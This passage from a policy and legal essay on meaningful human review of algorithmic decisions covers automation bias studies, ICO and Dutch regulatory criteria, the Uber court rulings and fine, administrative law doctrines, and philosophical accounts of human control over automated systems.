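Dividing the 5.6 points by the 30 percent of cases in which the unaided judge disagreed with the algorithm gives a switch rate of roughly 19 percent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 32 percent. The same rough calculation gives about 31 percent for families in Allegheny County's mandatory range, because workers alone would have left 42 percent of them uninvestigated and the tool reduced that share by 13 percentage points. The Allegheny figure is less reliable because it compares two periods and the label did not appear on screen for all of these families. Both rates are far below the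 87 percent in the benefits office's hypothetical test. Acceptance rates in Poland and Spain are above 90 percent, but their switch rates can't be calculated without knowing what staff would have decided alone.

The judge's resistance seems to have been reasonable. Showing the judge the recommendation did not make bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge, but they tested it in 2024 and models have improved greatly since.

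An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect on the judge. It also found suggestive evidence, from preliminary data, that seeing the scores led to more lenient decisions for women at every level of risk and harsher ones for men with high scores. If this pattern holds up, the judge used the scores differently for men and women, and an average effect close to zero would hide that difference.

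### Outputs that match what people already think

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's output more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. A reviewer's overall switch rate may not reveal it. Suppose an officer initially disagrees with 20 recommended refusals, 10 for ethnic minority claimants and 10 for other claimants. She then switches to refusal for 8 of the minority claimants and 2 of the others. Her overall switch rate is 50 percent, but she defers to the software four times as often when the claimant is from a minority.

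A Dutch research team tested for automation bias by asking people to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the team found no evidence of the bias. In a second experiment, the team also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

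When the team repeated the test with civil servants, it found no selective adherence. That experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The team suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the public.

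Studies of real decisions have also had mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so a favourable score helped white defendants more. In Allegheny County, by contrast, investigations of families in the mandatory range increased for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

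People can also follow an output that contradicts their assumptions if it contains the relevant information. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) paid participants to estimate how well people had done on a maths test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants estimated on the whole that women had done worse than men, although women had done better. When the average covered only people of the test-taker's gender, the gap in the estimates disappeared.

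A designer who removes gender from an algorithm to make it fairer may therefore leave the reviewer's own mistaken belief untouched. The result is preliminary and comes from a low-stakes task. Gillis and colleagues found that the participants' mistake was mostly about how education relates to maths ability for men and women, rather than a general belief that women are worse at maths. Someone with a firmer prejudice might be harder to correct.

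In another Dutch experiment, reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (published by early 2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. These officers also followed their professional judgement, trusting and following recommendations that agreed with their own intuition.

An officer who follows a recommendation because it matches her own judgment is agreeing with the software, not deferring to it. This is reassuring when the software is wrong and she is right. When she is wrong, the software has little chance of correcting her, and Selten and colleagues warn against expecting fair AI to remove human bias. A matching recommendation may also make her more confident than the evidence justifies and lead her to stop looking for facts that would change her mind.

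### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the tasks researchers choose. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault detection, where there is a correct answer that a person could in principle find. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a useful algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers have mostly observed it in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or students' grades. Every forecaster makes mistakes, so users of a forecasting tool have many chances to lose faith in it.

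Decisions about benefits, bail and child welfare often involve both checking facts and making forecasts. An officer can check whether a claimant declared his income last month, but can only forecast whether a child will come to harm next year. An office should not assume that staff who defer too much to the algorithm on one kind of task will also do so on the other.

Independent information probably matters more. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. They were interpreting the same image as the system, while the call workers in Allegheny County had heard the caller and could search the county's records. A mistaken score therefore often conflicted with something the call workers already knew.

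The Polish clerks show that independent information is not enough to make people override an algorithm. They had interviewed the jobseeker, but they had little time and might have to defend a changed profile to a supervisor. Complex tasks and time pressure also increased reliance on algorithms in experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. But needing a supervisor's approval does not always stop people from overriding. Allegheny's workers needed it to reject a mandatory label, and they still left about a third of the families with that label uninvestigated. The difference may lie in how supervisors respond. If supervisors usually agree to well-argued requests, asking takes a few minutes, whereas clerks who expect blame will avoid asking.

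Experience has less predictable effects. Allegheny's workers had learned to assess calls before they had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect this helped them. The researchers could not say whether people hired later, who had never worked without the score, would do as well. Experience did not protect the radiologists from automation bias, but even an experienced radiologist has no second source to consult when an image is ambiguous.

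People can also respond differently to a mistake depending on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention research on Maryland courts, where human errors had produced some incorrect sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Call workers were better at correcting scores that understated the danger to a child than scores that overstated it. One possible explanation for both patterns is that reviewers look harder for a mistake when the output would lead to the outcome they most want to avoid. Neither study was designed to test this, but if it is right, an office cannot infer how its staff treat wrongful refusals from how they treat wrongful payments.

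### What has been tested as a remedy

Organisations that worry about deference often add explanations to the software's output, but repeated tests of this remedy have had discouraging results. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. In a study of Facebook's news feed cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, explanations helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was right.

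An explanation may help more if the reviewer can check it against other information. If the screen in Allegheny County had shown "previous referrals: 0", a worker who had just read about two referrals would have noticed the error. But she might also have trusted the summary and never opened the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, but the county displayed only the score, so its data cannot show which would have occurred.

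The tools in these field studies gave staff a score, a category or a brief recommendation. A language model can write the benefits officer a complete draft refusal, with a fluent explanation every time. The experiments on explanations give reason to expect that officers would accept such drafts more often, including the wrong ones, though people might react differently to a full page of argument than to a list of factors.

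Warnings are another common proposal. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain predictions. "Selective abstention" withholds the prediction, so the reviewer decides alone, while "selective friction" shows it to her with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the prediction is 50-50.

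Suppose the benefits office's fraud scores are probabilities, expressed as percentages, and the office flags any score with an entropy above 0.8 bits. Scores between about 25 and 75 would be flagged. A score of 91 has an entropy of only 0.44 bits, so it would not be flagged, even if it was that high only because someone had typed the claimant's income into the wrong field. The flag would draw the officer's attention to borderline cases, but she might check unflagged cases less carefully, including those where the score is confident but wrong.

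Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags to abstention, largely on legal grounds, but say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions in practice. People often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty. Abstention assumes that an unaided person does better on the cases the model finds hard, but a loan officer can't know whether a borrower will repay in three years either. Models also tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so abstention would make members of those groups wait for a manual decision more often.

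There is more advice about training than evidence that it works. The EDPS responds to the mammogram study by suggesting that radiologists learn the strengths and weaknesses of AI tools and see the system's confidence level. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment, as the EDPS describes it, measured the harm from wrong AI suggestions and did not test whether either idea would reduce it. The Allegheny results suggest a different kind of training, in which new staff learn to decide cases from the raw records before they see a score. The county could test this by training some recruits without the tool for their first three months and comparing how often they and other recruits later catch a wrong score.

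Some indirect evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's output. The Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched a view they already held, and a blind judgement ensures that every reviewer has such a view. But none of the field studies above tested this procedure, and the police result adds to the worry that people will defend a wrong first answer against a correct output. An office that tries it should count how many switches to a correct answer it loses, as well as how many switches to a wrong answer it prevents.

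De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. Polish clerks also had to answer to their supervisors, but they deferred almost completely, probably because they had to justify only their overrides. A benefits office could test this explanation by randomly assigning half its teams to give a reason for every decision, while the others explain only their overrides. If the first group catches more planted errors without overriding more sound outputs, the office should extend the rule to everyone.

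## What regulators and courts require of the human reviewer

Regulators rarely have evidence as good as that from the trial in Dane County or the faulty scores in Allegheny County. To judge whether an officer was really involved in refusing a claim, they usually have to rely on her working conditions and any record she left. Many of them use a standard that suits this limited evidence, counting her involvement as meaningful if she has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them in each case.

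The office largely determines whether the reviewer has authority, information and time, so those conditions mainly concern how central the algorithm is. Whether she uses them concerns how far she defers to it. Colin would fail this test even though he had the same powers and the same kind of files as Ines. An officer who can pause a refusal but not reverse it would also fail, however carefully she reads.

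### What the British, Dutch and Californian regulators ask for

In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where her review can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
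- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it every time she decides about a person. Spot checks are therefore not enough, because if an office reviews one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated. The office should also record how the reviewer took part.

The consultation on this draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In July the ICO still listed the guidance as in development, and the draft appears to be the latest version.

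The five criteria do not include time, although a reviewer with thirty seconds for each file could hardly meet the last of them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers time under its own heading. (By "intervention" the authority mainly means the part a person plays before the decision is made, which British law calls "involvement".) The authority considers a review less meaningful the less time the reviewer has, and it advises organisations to check whether staff have a daily quota. It sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the case.

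The Dutch authority also looks for obstacles that keep reviewers from using their formal powers. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee. She sees at once that the alert is about the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to correct the system. The authority also cites the Polish job centres, where a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

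The Dutch authority asks for more than the ICO on the information a reviewer can consider. The reviewer must be able to decide whether facts outside the algorithm's data matter, or the decision could still count as solely automated. Software might treat a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or misread an empty address field when the person's address is protected. In the benefits office, an officer who checked only the records behind the score might satisfy the ICO's last criterion and never see the hospital letter. The authority accepts that looking further has drawbacks, since a request for more documents can burden the claimant and reviewers have biases of their own.

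Both regulators expect the reviewer to understand the algorithm. The Dutch authority says that judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision unaided, and suggests that a caseworker and a colleague who knows the system could decide together. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not accept results uncritically.

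California's privacy rules define human involvement in the same way, but more briefly. Their definition is binding, unlike the British and Dutch guidance.

| | ICO draft | Dutch draft | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Discretion to alter the decision | The same, with no practical obstacles or punishment for using it | Authority to make or change the decision |
| **Competence** | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | General understanding of the algorithm, plus the skills the decision itself needs | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output |
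| **Information** | Data and factors behind the decision | Those, plus room to add other relevant facts | The output and any other relevant information |
| **Time** | Not listed | Enough for the kind of decision | Not in the definition, though the agency says analysis includes spending the necessary time |
| **Use in each case** | Required | A question organisations should ask themselves | Not spelled out |

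The Dutch authority finished its guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version still requires reviewers to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

### Candidates marked green, amber and red

When the ICO examined automated recruitment, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions. They said hiring managers looked at the scores and chose manually who advanced. But the ICO found that in practice many rejections were solely automated.

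In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's colour rating and answers. She was trained to review every score, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the green candidates had a real human decision, but that she rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

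Unlike the employer whose software removed 900 applications before anyone saw them, this manager has every file and full authority over each one. The software is therefore equally central for all the candidates, but she defers to it for only some of them. An inspector who read only the manual and the training slides would approve the whole process.

Suppose there are 300 candidates, of whom 60 are green, 90 amber and 150 red, and that reading each one properly takes ten minutes. Reading the green candidates takes 10 hours, and reading the red ones would take another 25. The ICO lets the employer either make sure that a human really considers every candidate or treat the unread rejections as automated, in which case it must give those candidates the Article 22C safeguards.

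Because of this choice, a candidate rejected at a glance over a red rating can demand that a person look again, but an amber candidate whom the manager rejected after ten minutes' reading has no such right under Article 22C, even if she misread his answers. He can't tell whether she read them, and neither can the employer unless she keeps a record. The employer would be safest offering the safeguards to everyone it rejects. The ICO gives similar advice to organisations that cannot tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

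A glance is sometimes enough, as when the job requires a driving licence and the candidate has none. The ICO accepts that employers may filter by specific criteria they have set in advance, and elsewhere explains that when software only applies a simple human rule, the human has made the decision. A suitability score needs more than a glance because it combines many answers, and the colour red doesn't show which ones counted against the candidate.

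These findings cast doubt on official estimates of how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, says that 1 percent of British businesses reported using them in 2024. It notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that true use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But employers in the recruitment study also used this label, often wrongly. In another survey that the assessment cites, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, which the manager in the case study could also truthfully say.

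### Warnings on uncertain outputs

A warning that appears only on uncertain outputs can divide claimants in the same way as the colour ratings. Suppose the benefits office's software flags 150 of 1,000 claims as uncertain, and is wrong on 45 of those and 34 of the other 850. At 15 minutes per claim, an officer who reads only the flagged claims spends 37.5 hours instead of 250 and has a chance to correct more than half the mistakes.

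This is a sensible way to ration her time. But if she signs the other 850 decisions without considering them, they are solely automated by the ICO's criteria, because a human has to take part in each one. The 34 people with a wrong, high-confidence result would have had no human review. The office would have to give all 850 people the safeguards for automated decisions or find time to read their claims.

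The Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen cases to those the algorithm picks, so that reviewers cannot trust its selection blindly. Reviewing 50 unflagged claims, like the employer's sample of rejected applications, would show the office roughly what it is missing, but the other 800 claimants would still get no human review.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided two cases against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software flagged suspicious patterns and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

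That procedure would meet much of the regulators' account on paper. The court nevertheless held that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated decisions. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, quotes its conclusion that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's messages to the three did not specify what they had done wrong, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them to hear their side. Nor had Uber made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to the passages quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). (Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers.)

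The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with them before closing the account, which the court found enough to make real human involvement plausible.

Uber lost the other three claims for lack of evidence. The judges found that it had failed to explain how its employees influenced the result, not that the risk team had clicked without thinking. A protocol was not enough, since it does not prove that anyone followed it. The ruling puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which has the records. Biber also reports that the court took into account that the team worked in Kraków. The distance should matter little in itself, since the team could have phoned drivers in London, and the lack of any sign that it did is the stronger point against Uber.

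An interview with the driver is good evidence of meaningful human control because it can give the reviewer facts the software lacks. It isn't conclusive, since a company could hold a five-minute interview after making up its mind. A court could also ask how often such interviews had led the company to keep a driver's account open.

In the other two cases, drivers wanted information about the companies' algorithms. The court treated several other processes as automated decisions, including ride assignment, fare calculation and Ola's "fraud probability scores". Each fare is small, but the court described Uber's pricing as a series of decisions that together determine what a driver can earn.

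Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary, that the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court required this disclosure only for solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information in 2020 where the decision was only partly automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human finally makes.

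The court found that a human had been involved in the fourth driver's case, so the driver also lost the claim to an explanation of the software. People in that position are better off only if the human's involvement protected them more than the lost rights would have.

### The Dutch fine of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €824,990,000. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) describes it as the second-largest GDPR fine yet. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

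*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, summarises the Dutch authority's main findings about Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. These decisions counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automation.

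Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it *no longer* permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That is hard to reconcile with the denial, unless the report paraphrased Uber loosely.

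Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, its reply does not address the finding on temporary ones. A review that begins after the suspension is human intervention, and the driver earns nothing through the app until the review ends.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 46 percent of the legal maximum, which is 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It also reports that Uber has appealed and that, according to the authority, the company has stopped the conduct.

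The fine shows how costly it can be to leave out human reviewers, but it gives little guidance on how to judge a reviewer who is present. The case involved no reviewer, so the authority did not have to measure how far one deferred to the algorithm. The 2023 ruling is the more useful precedent for an office where somebody signs every decision.

The regulators' account of human review is of little help when decisions are made too fast for a person to review. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim from 2026, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. Nobody could study each fare while a passenger waits. If these count as significant decisions, the outcome will depend on whether one of the exceptions in Article 22 allows Uber to automate them.

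### Fettering, delegation and the duty to inquire

The Article 22C safeguards in British data protection law cover only solely automated decisions, which leaves a gap like the one in the fourth Uber driver's case. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, turns to administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers. It applies to a council's decisions whether they are automated or assisted, but it generally does not help people turned down by a bank or a private employer.

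English administrative law has long forbidden officials to "fetter" a discretion by following a policy so rigidly that no exception is possible. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials had been willing to listen to the company's case for an exception. A benefits office that has discretion under the law may likewise adopt a general practice of refusing claims that an algorithm scores above 90, but it may not tell officers to ignore a claimant who has something new to say.

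Officials also may not hand a decision to someone the law has not authorised to make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister's policy was to refuse permission to dig gravel from good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed a refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision. An officer who refuses every claim the software flags is in much the same position as the housing minister.

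Parliament can authorise a computer to make decisions. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer can make certain benefit decisions for the minister, so long as an official is responsible for its operation. A council without a similar power would find it difficult to defend Colin's refusals if a claimant could prove how he made them.

The Tameside duty concerns the information a decision-maker must gather. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected councillors had dropped. He believed they had left too little time to select pupils for the grammar schools they wanted to keep. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask himself the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

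For the housing claimant, the right question is whether he is entitled to support, and the officer can answer at most part of it from a fraud score. If his claim form mentions a hospital stay and she refuses the claim without looking into it, she may have breached the duty even if she thought hard about the score. The duty therefore covers a failure that a test of authority and attention could miss. It could arguably also require the council to find out how often the software is wrong about people like him.

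Courts apply the duty leniently. They let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have stopped investigating when it did. The claimant must also go to court promptly, normally within three months, and may not know that a score existed.

### Does a decision need a mental process?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court had to decide whether a letter that no human had considered could contain a decision. Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, received a letter in a tax official's name that gave a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described it as including interest. He paid it, but the tax office then demanded more interest and explained that the letter was a mistake. The official had entered information into a template system, which generated the letter, and had not seen it before it went out.

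Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be let off the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology because authorities increasingly make complex decisions without human mental processes.

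A lack of human thought gives people extra protection under Article 22, but it left Mr Pintarich with nothing he could hold the tax office to. Kerr's view seems fairer to people who receive such letters, since they cannot see how an authority produced them and need to rely on them. The majority also reasonably worried that, on Kerr's view, a typing error could cancel a large debt.

The ruling does not specify how much thought is enough. Colin at least meant to refuse the claims he signed, and that intention might count as a mental process even though he considered none of the evidence. A court could accept that he made a decision and still find that he failed to inquire, or that his part in the decision was not meaningful.

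### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitable person in suitable conditions can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that this assumption is usually false. People often can't do what the policies require. The policies also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the human who checks it, and vendors and agencies can blame that human when the tool does harm.

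The findings on bail judges support him. Judges have authority, training and information, yet most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made overrides that were no better than random ones. Such a judge could still meet every criterion on the ICO's list.

Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Biber reaches the related conclusion that human oversight alone cannot legitimise a system or its decisions.

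The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has a similar concern about blame. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a benefits officer, who is further from the design of the software than her council is.

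Regulators can reasonably reply to Green that if reviewers cannot catch a system's mistakes, their involvement is not meaningful, so the organisation has to treat its decisions as automated and accept the legal consequences. Evidence that people oversee algorithms badly would then count against the organisation instead of protecting it. The Dutch authority goes some way towards this by recommending that organisations plant misleading outputs to see whether reviewers notice, change the process when they do not, and avoid making reviewers responsible for the whole system.

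The reply depends on regulators asking for such evidence. The ICO's criteria cover what a reviewer should have and do, but not how many mistakes she should catch. An employer could document her training, her authority and the ten minutes she spends on each file without anyone learning that her overrides were random. The ICO could close much of this gap by asking organisations that claim meaningful involvement for a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

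Green's objection also concerns the software itself, so even good evidence about the reviewer would not fully answer it. Software that predicts fraud from something irrelevant should not be used, however skilfully an officer corrects it. The Dutch authority makes a similar point, warning that a long list of questions about human review can hide the larger problem that using the algorithm, or making the decision at all, is wrong.

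Other areas of law apply to the tool itself. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for those steps, because people also make mistakes. Green is right that a competent reviewer cannot justify a bad tool, which is a reason to regulate tools as well as reviewers. The regulators' account is still useful for identifying decisions in which no human really took part.

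### The EU proposal and the British code

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that they may do so even where a human could have decided instead. The proposal had not become law when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. If it passes, EU companies may have less reason to add a token reviewer, as is already the case for British companies.

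In Britain, regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, as Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports. The code will carry more weight than the draft guidance. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases.

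The code was still in preparation in the autumn. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO was collecting evidence for it on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. The five criteria were written for a person reviewing a single recommendation. An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so the ICO will have to decide which of those steps a human must be able to change.

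## Accounts based on reasons, responsibility and purpose

Regulators look for a reviewer who has authority and competence and uses both in each case. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed quite different accounts of what makes human control meaningful. On one account, people can control a decision that no reviewer sees. On others, an officer who meets every criterion on the ICO's list may still lack control because of the kind of judgement the software makes or what her managers do afterwards.

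The cases of three officers in the benefits office show where the accounts differ. Each officer has formal power to grant or refuse a claim and signs letters in their own name.

- Ines opens every file, understands the fraud score and has her managers' support. She has agreed with all 200 of the software's draft refusals, but she would have granted any claim she thought sound.
- Owen has full authority and reads his files, but nobody can tell him what raises or lowers a score. If a claim looks sound and the score is high, he assumes the software has found something he missed, and he signs the refusal.
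- Farida understands the software and its weaknesses, and overrides about a dozen refusals a month. Her manager changes every one of them back without opening the file, and the refusals go out over her name.

### Control as a response to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from an account by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza of when people are responsible for their actions. On this account, a person needs "guidance control" over an action, which means that the process leading to the action must respond to good reasons for acting differently and must be the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone needs rescuing in the street fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to go out but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important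 matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose that method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to systems made up of people and machines:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they changed.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

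A system can give right answers without tracking. In one of their examples, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a system tracks therefore depends on what it would do if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

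For a housing claim, the test is whether the claimant would have received the money if his claim had been sound. He would have if Ines had handled it, but Colin, who never opens a file, would have paid him only if the software had given him a low score. An inspector can check for tracking by planting errors.

Neither condition requires a person to review each decision. Suppose councillors decide to make an extra heating payment to everyone over 75 who receives housing support, because cold homes are dangerous for older people. A program reads each person's date of birth and makes the payment, and no officer looks at any case. If someone corrects a date of birth, the payment changes. If the councillors lower the age to 70, a programmer changes one number and the next payments follow the new rule. The head of the benefits service knows how the program works and where its records are unreliable,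 and she accepts that she must answer for wrong payments.

On this account, these payments are under meaningful human control even though no human takes part in the individual decisions. The program makes each decision entirely, so it is as central as it can be, and there is no reviewer who could defer to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence even for weapons. They hold that control does not require someone close to the outcome in time and space, so people could in principle control a weapon that selects its own targets. In 2018, however, they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

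An organisation can also gain control by keeping difficult cases away from the system. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city could give such cars separate lanes. A council could let software pay the simplest claims and send any claim that mentions a hospital stay to an officer.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers who built the fraud software know that it is unreliable for self-employed people, but assume the council will allow for this and don't feel responsible for the refusals. The council's manager accepts responsibility for them, but believes the score is reliable for everyone. Since nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility, as the condition requires, the refusals are outside meaningful human control.

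The account's main difficulty is that it leaves open whose reasons the system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and accept that a system can be under control while serving bad goals. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is to blame for the attack.

That is the right result for assigning blame, but it offers claimants little protection. A council that sets its software to refuse borderline claims to save money may control its refusals as fully as a council that sets it to follow the law. A critic who says the first council lacks control has to show that the relevant reasons are the entitlement rules and not the budget. People who accept the definition of tracking can still disagree about which reasons are relevant.

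### Keeping value judgements for people

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, turns from the people around the machine to the decisions they hand over to it. He distinguishes three kinds of output, which a program that classifies photographs could produce from a single picture:

- A descriptive output reports what is there, such as a man, a black bag or an indoor setting.
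- A thick evaluative output combines a description with a value judgement. "Suspicious" is an example, because it suggests something about how the man looks or behaves and also implies that this is bad.
- A thin evaluative output, such as "bad", gives the judgement with almost no description.

Robbins would restrict machines to descriptive outputs, especially machines whose workings are opaque. Software could report that a man is alone and loitering, and a person would then decide whether that made him suspicious.

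His argument is about who chooses the grounds for a judgement. If residents of a white neighbourhood keep reporting people to the police as "suspicious" only because they are Black, others can expose that ground and hold the residents to account. When an opaque system labels someone "suspicious", nobody knows the ground, so people lose control over what counts as suspicious in general, as well as over the particular case.

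Solove and Matsumi (2024) support the same division of labour. They argue that machines decide fundamentally differently from people, especially when a decision needs a moral or value judgement. Automated decisions also tend to rely too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes what is being decided. For example, a council that used to ask whether a family was coping might end up asking how many payments the family had missed.

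Some of the benefits office's outputs are easy to classify. "The bank statements show £300 a month that the claim form does not mention" is descriptive, and an officer can check it. "High fraud risk" is thick because it both describes a pattern in the records and casts suspicion on the claimant. A draft refusal is also evaluative, since it recommends refusing the claim.

The score of 91 is harder to classify. If it means that 91 of every 100 similar claims proved fraudulent, it is a prediction that the office can check over many claims. But somebody had to decide which past claims to label as fraud, and "fraud" is a thick word. It implies dishonesty as well as a false statement, and the records may not show whether a false statement was a lie or an honest mistake.

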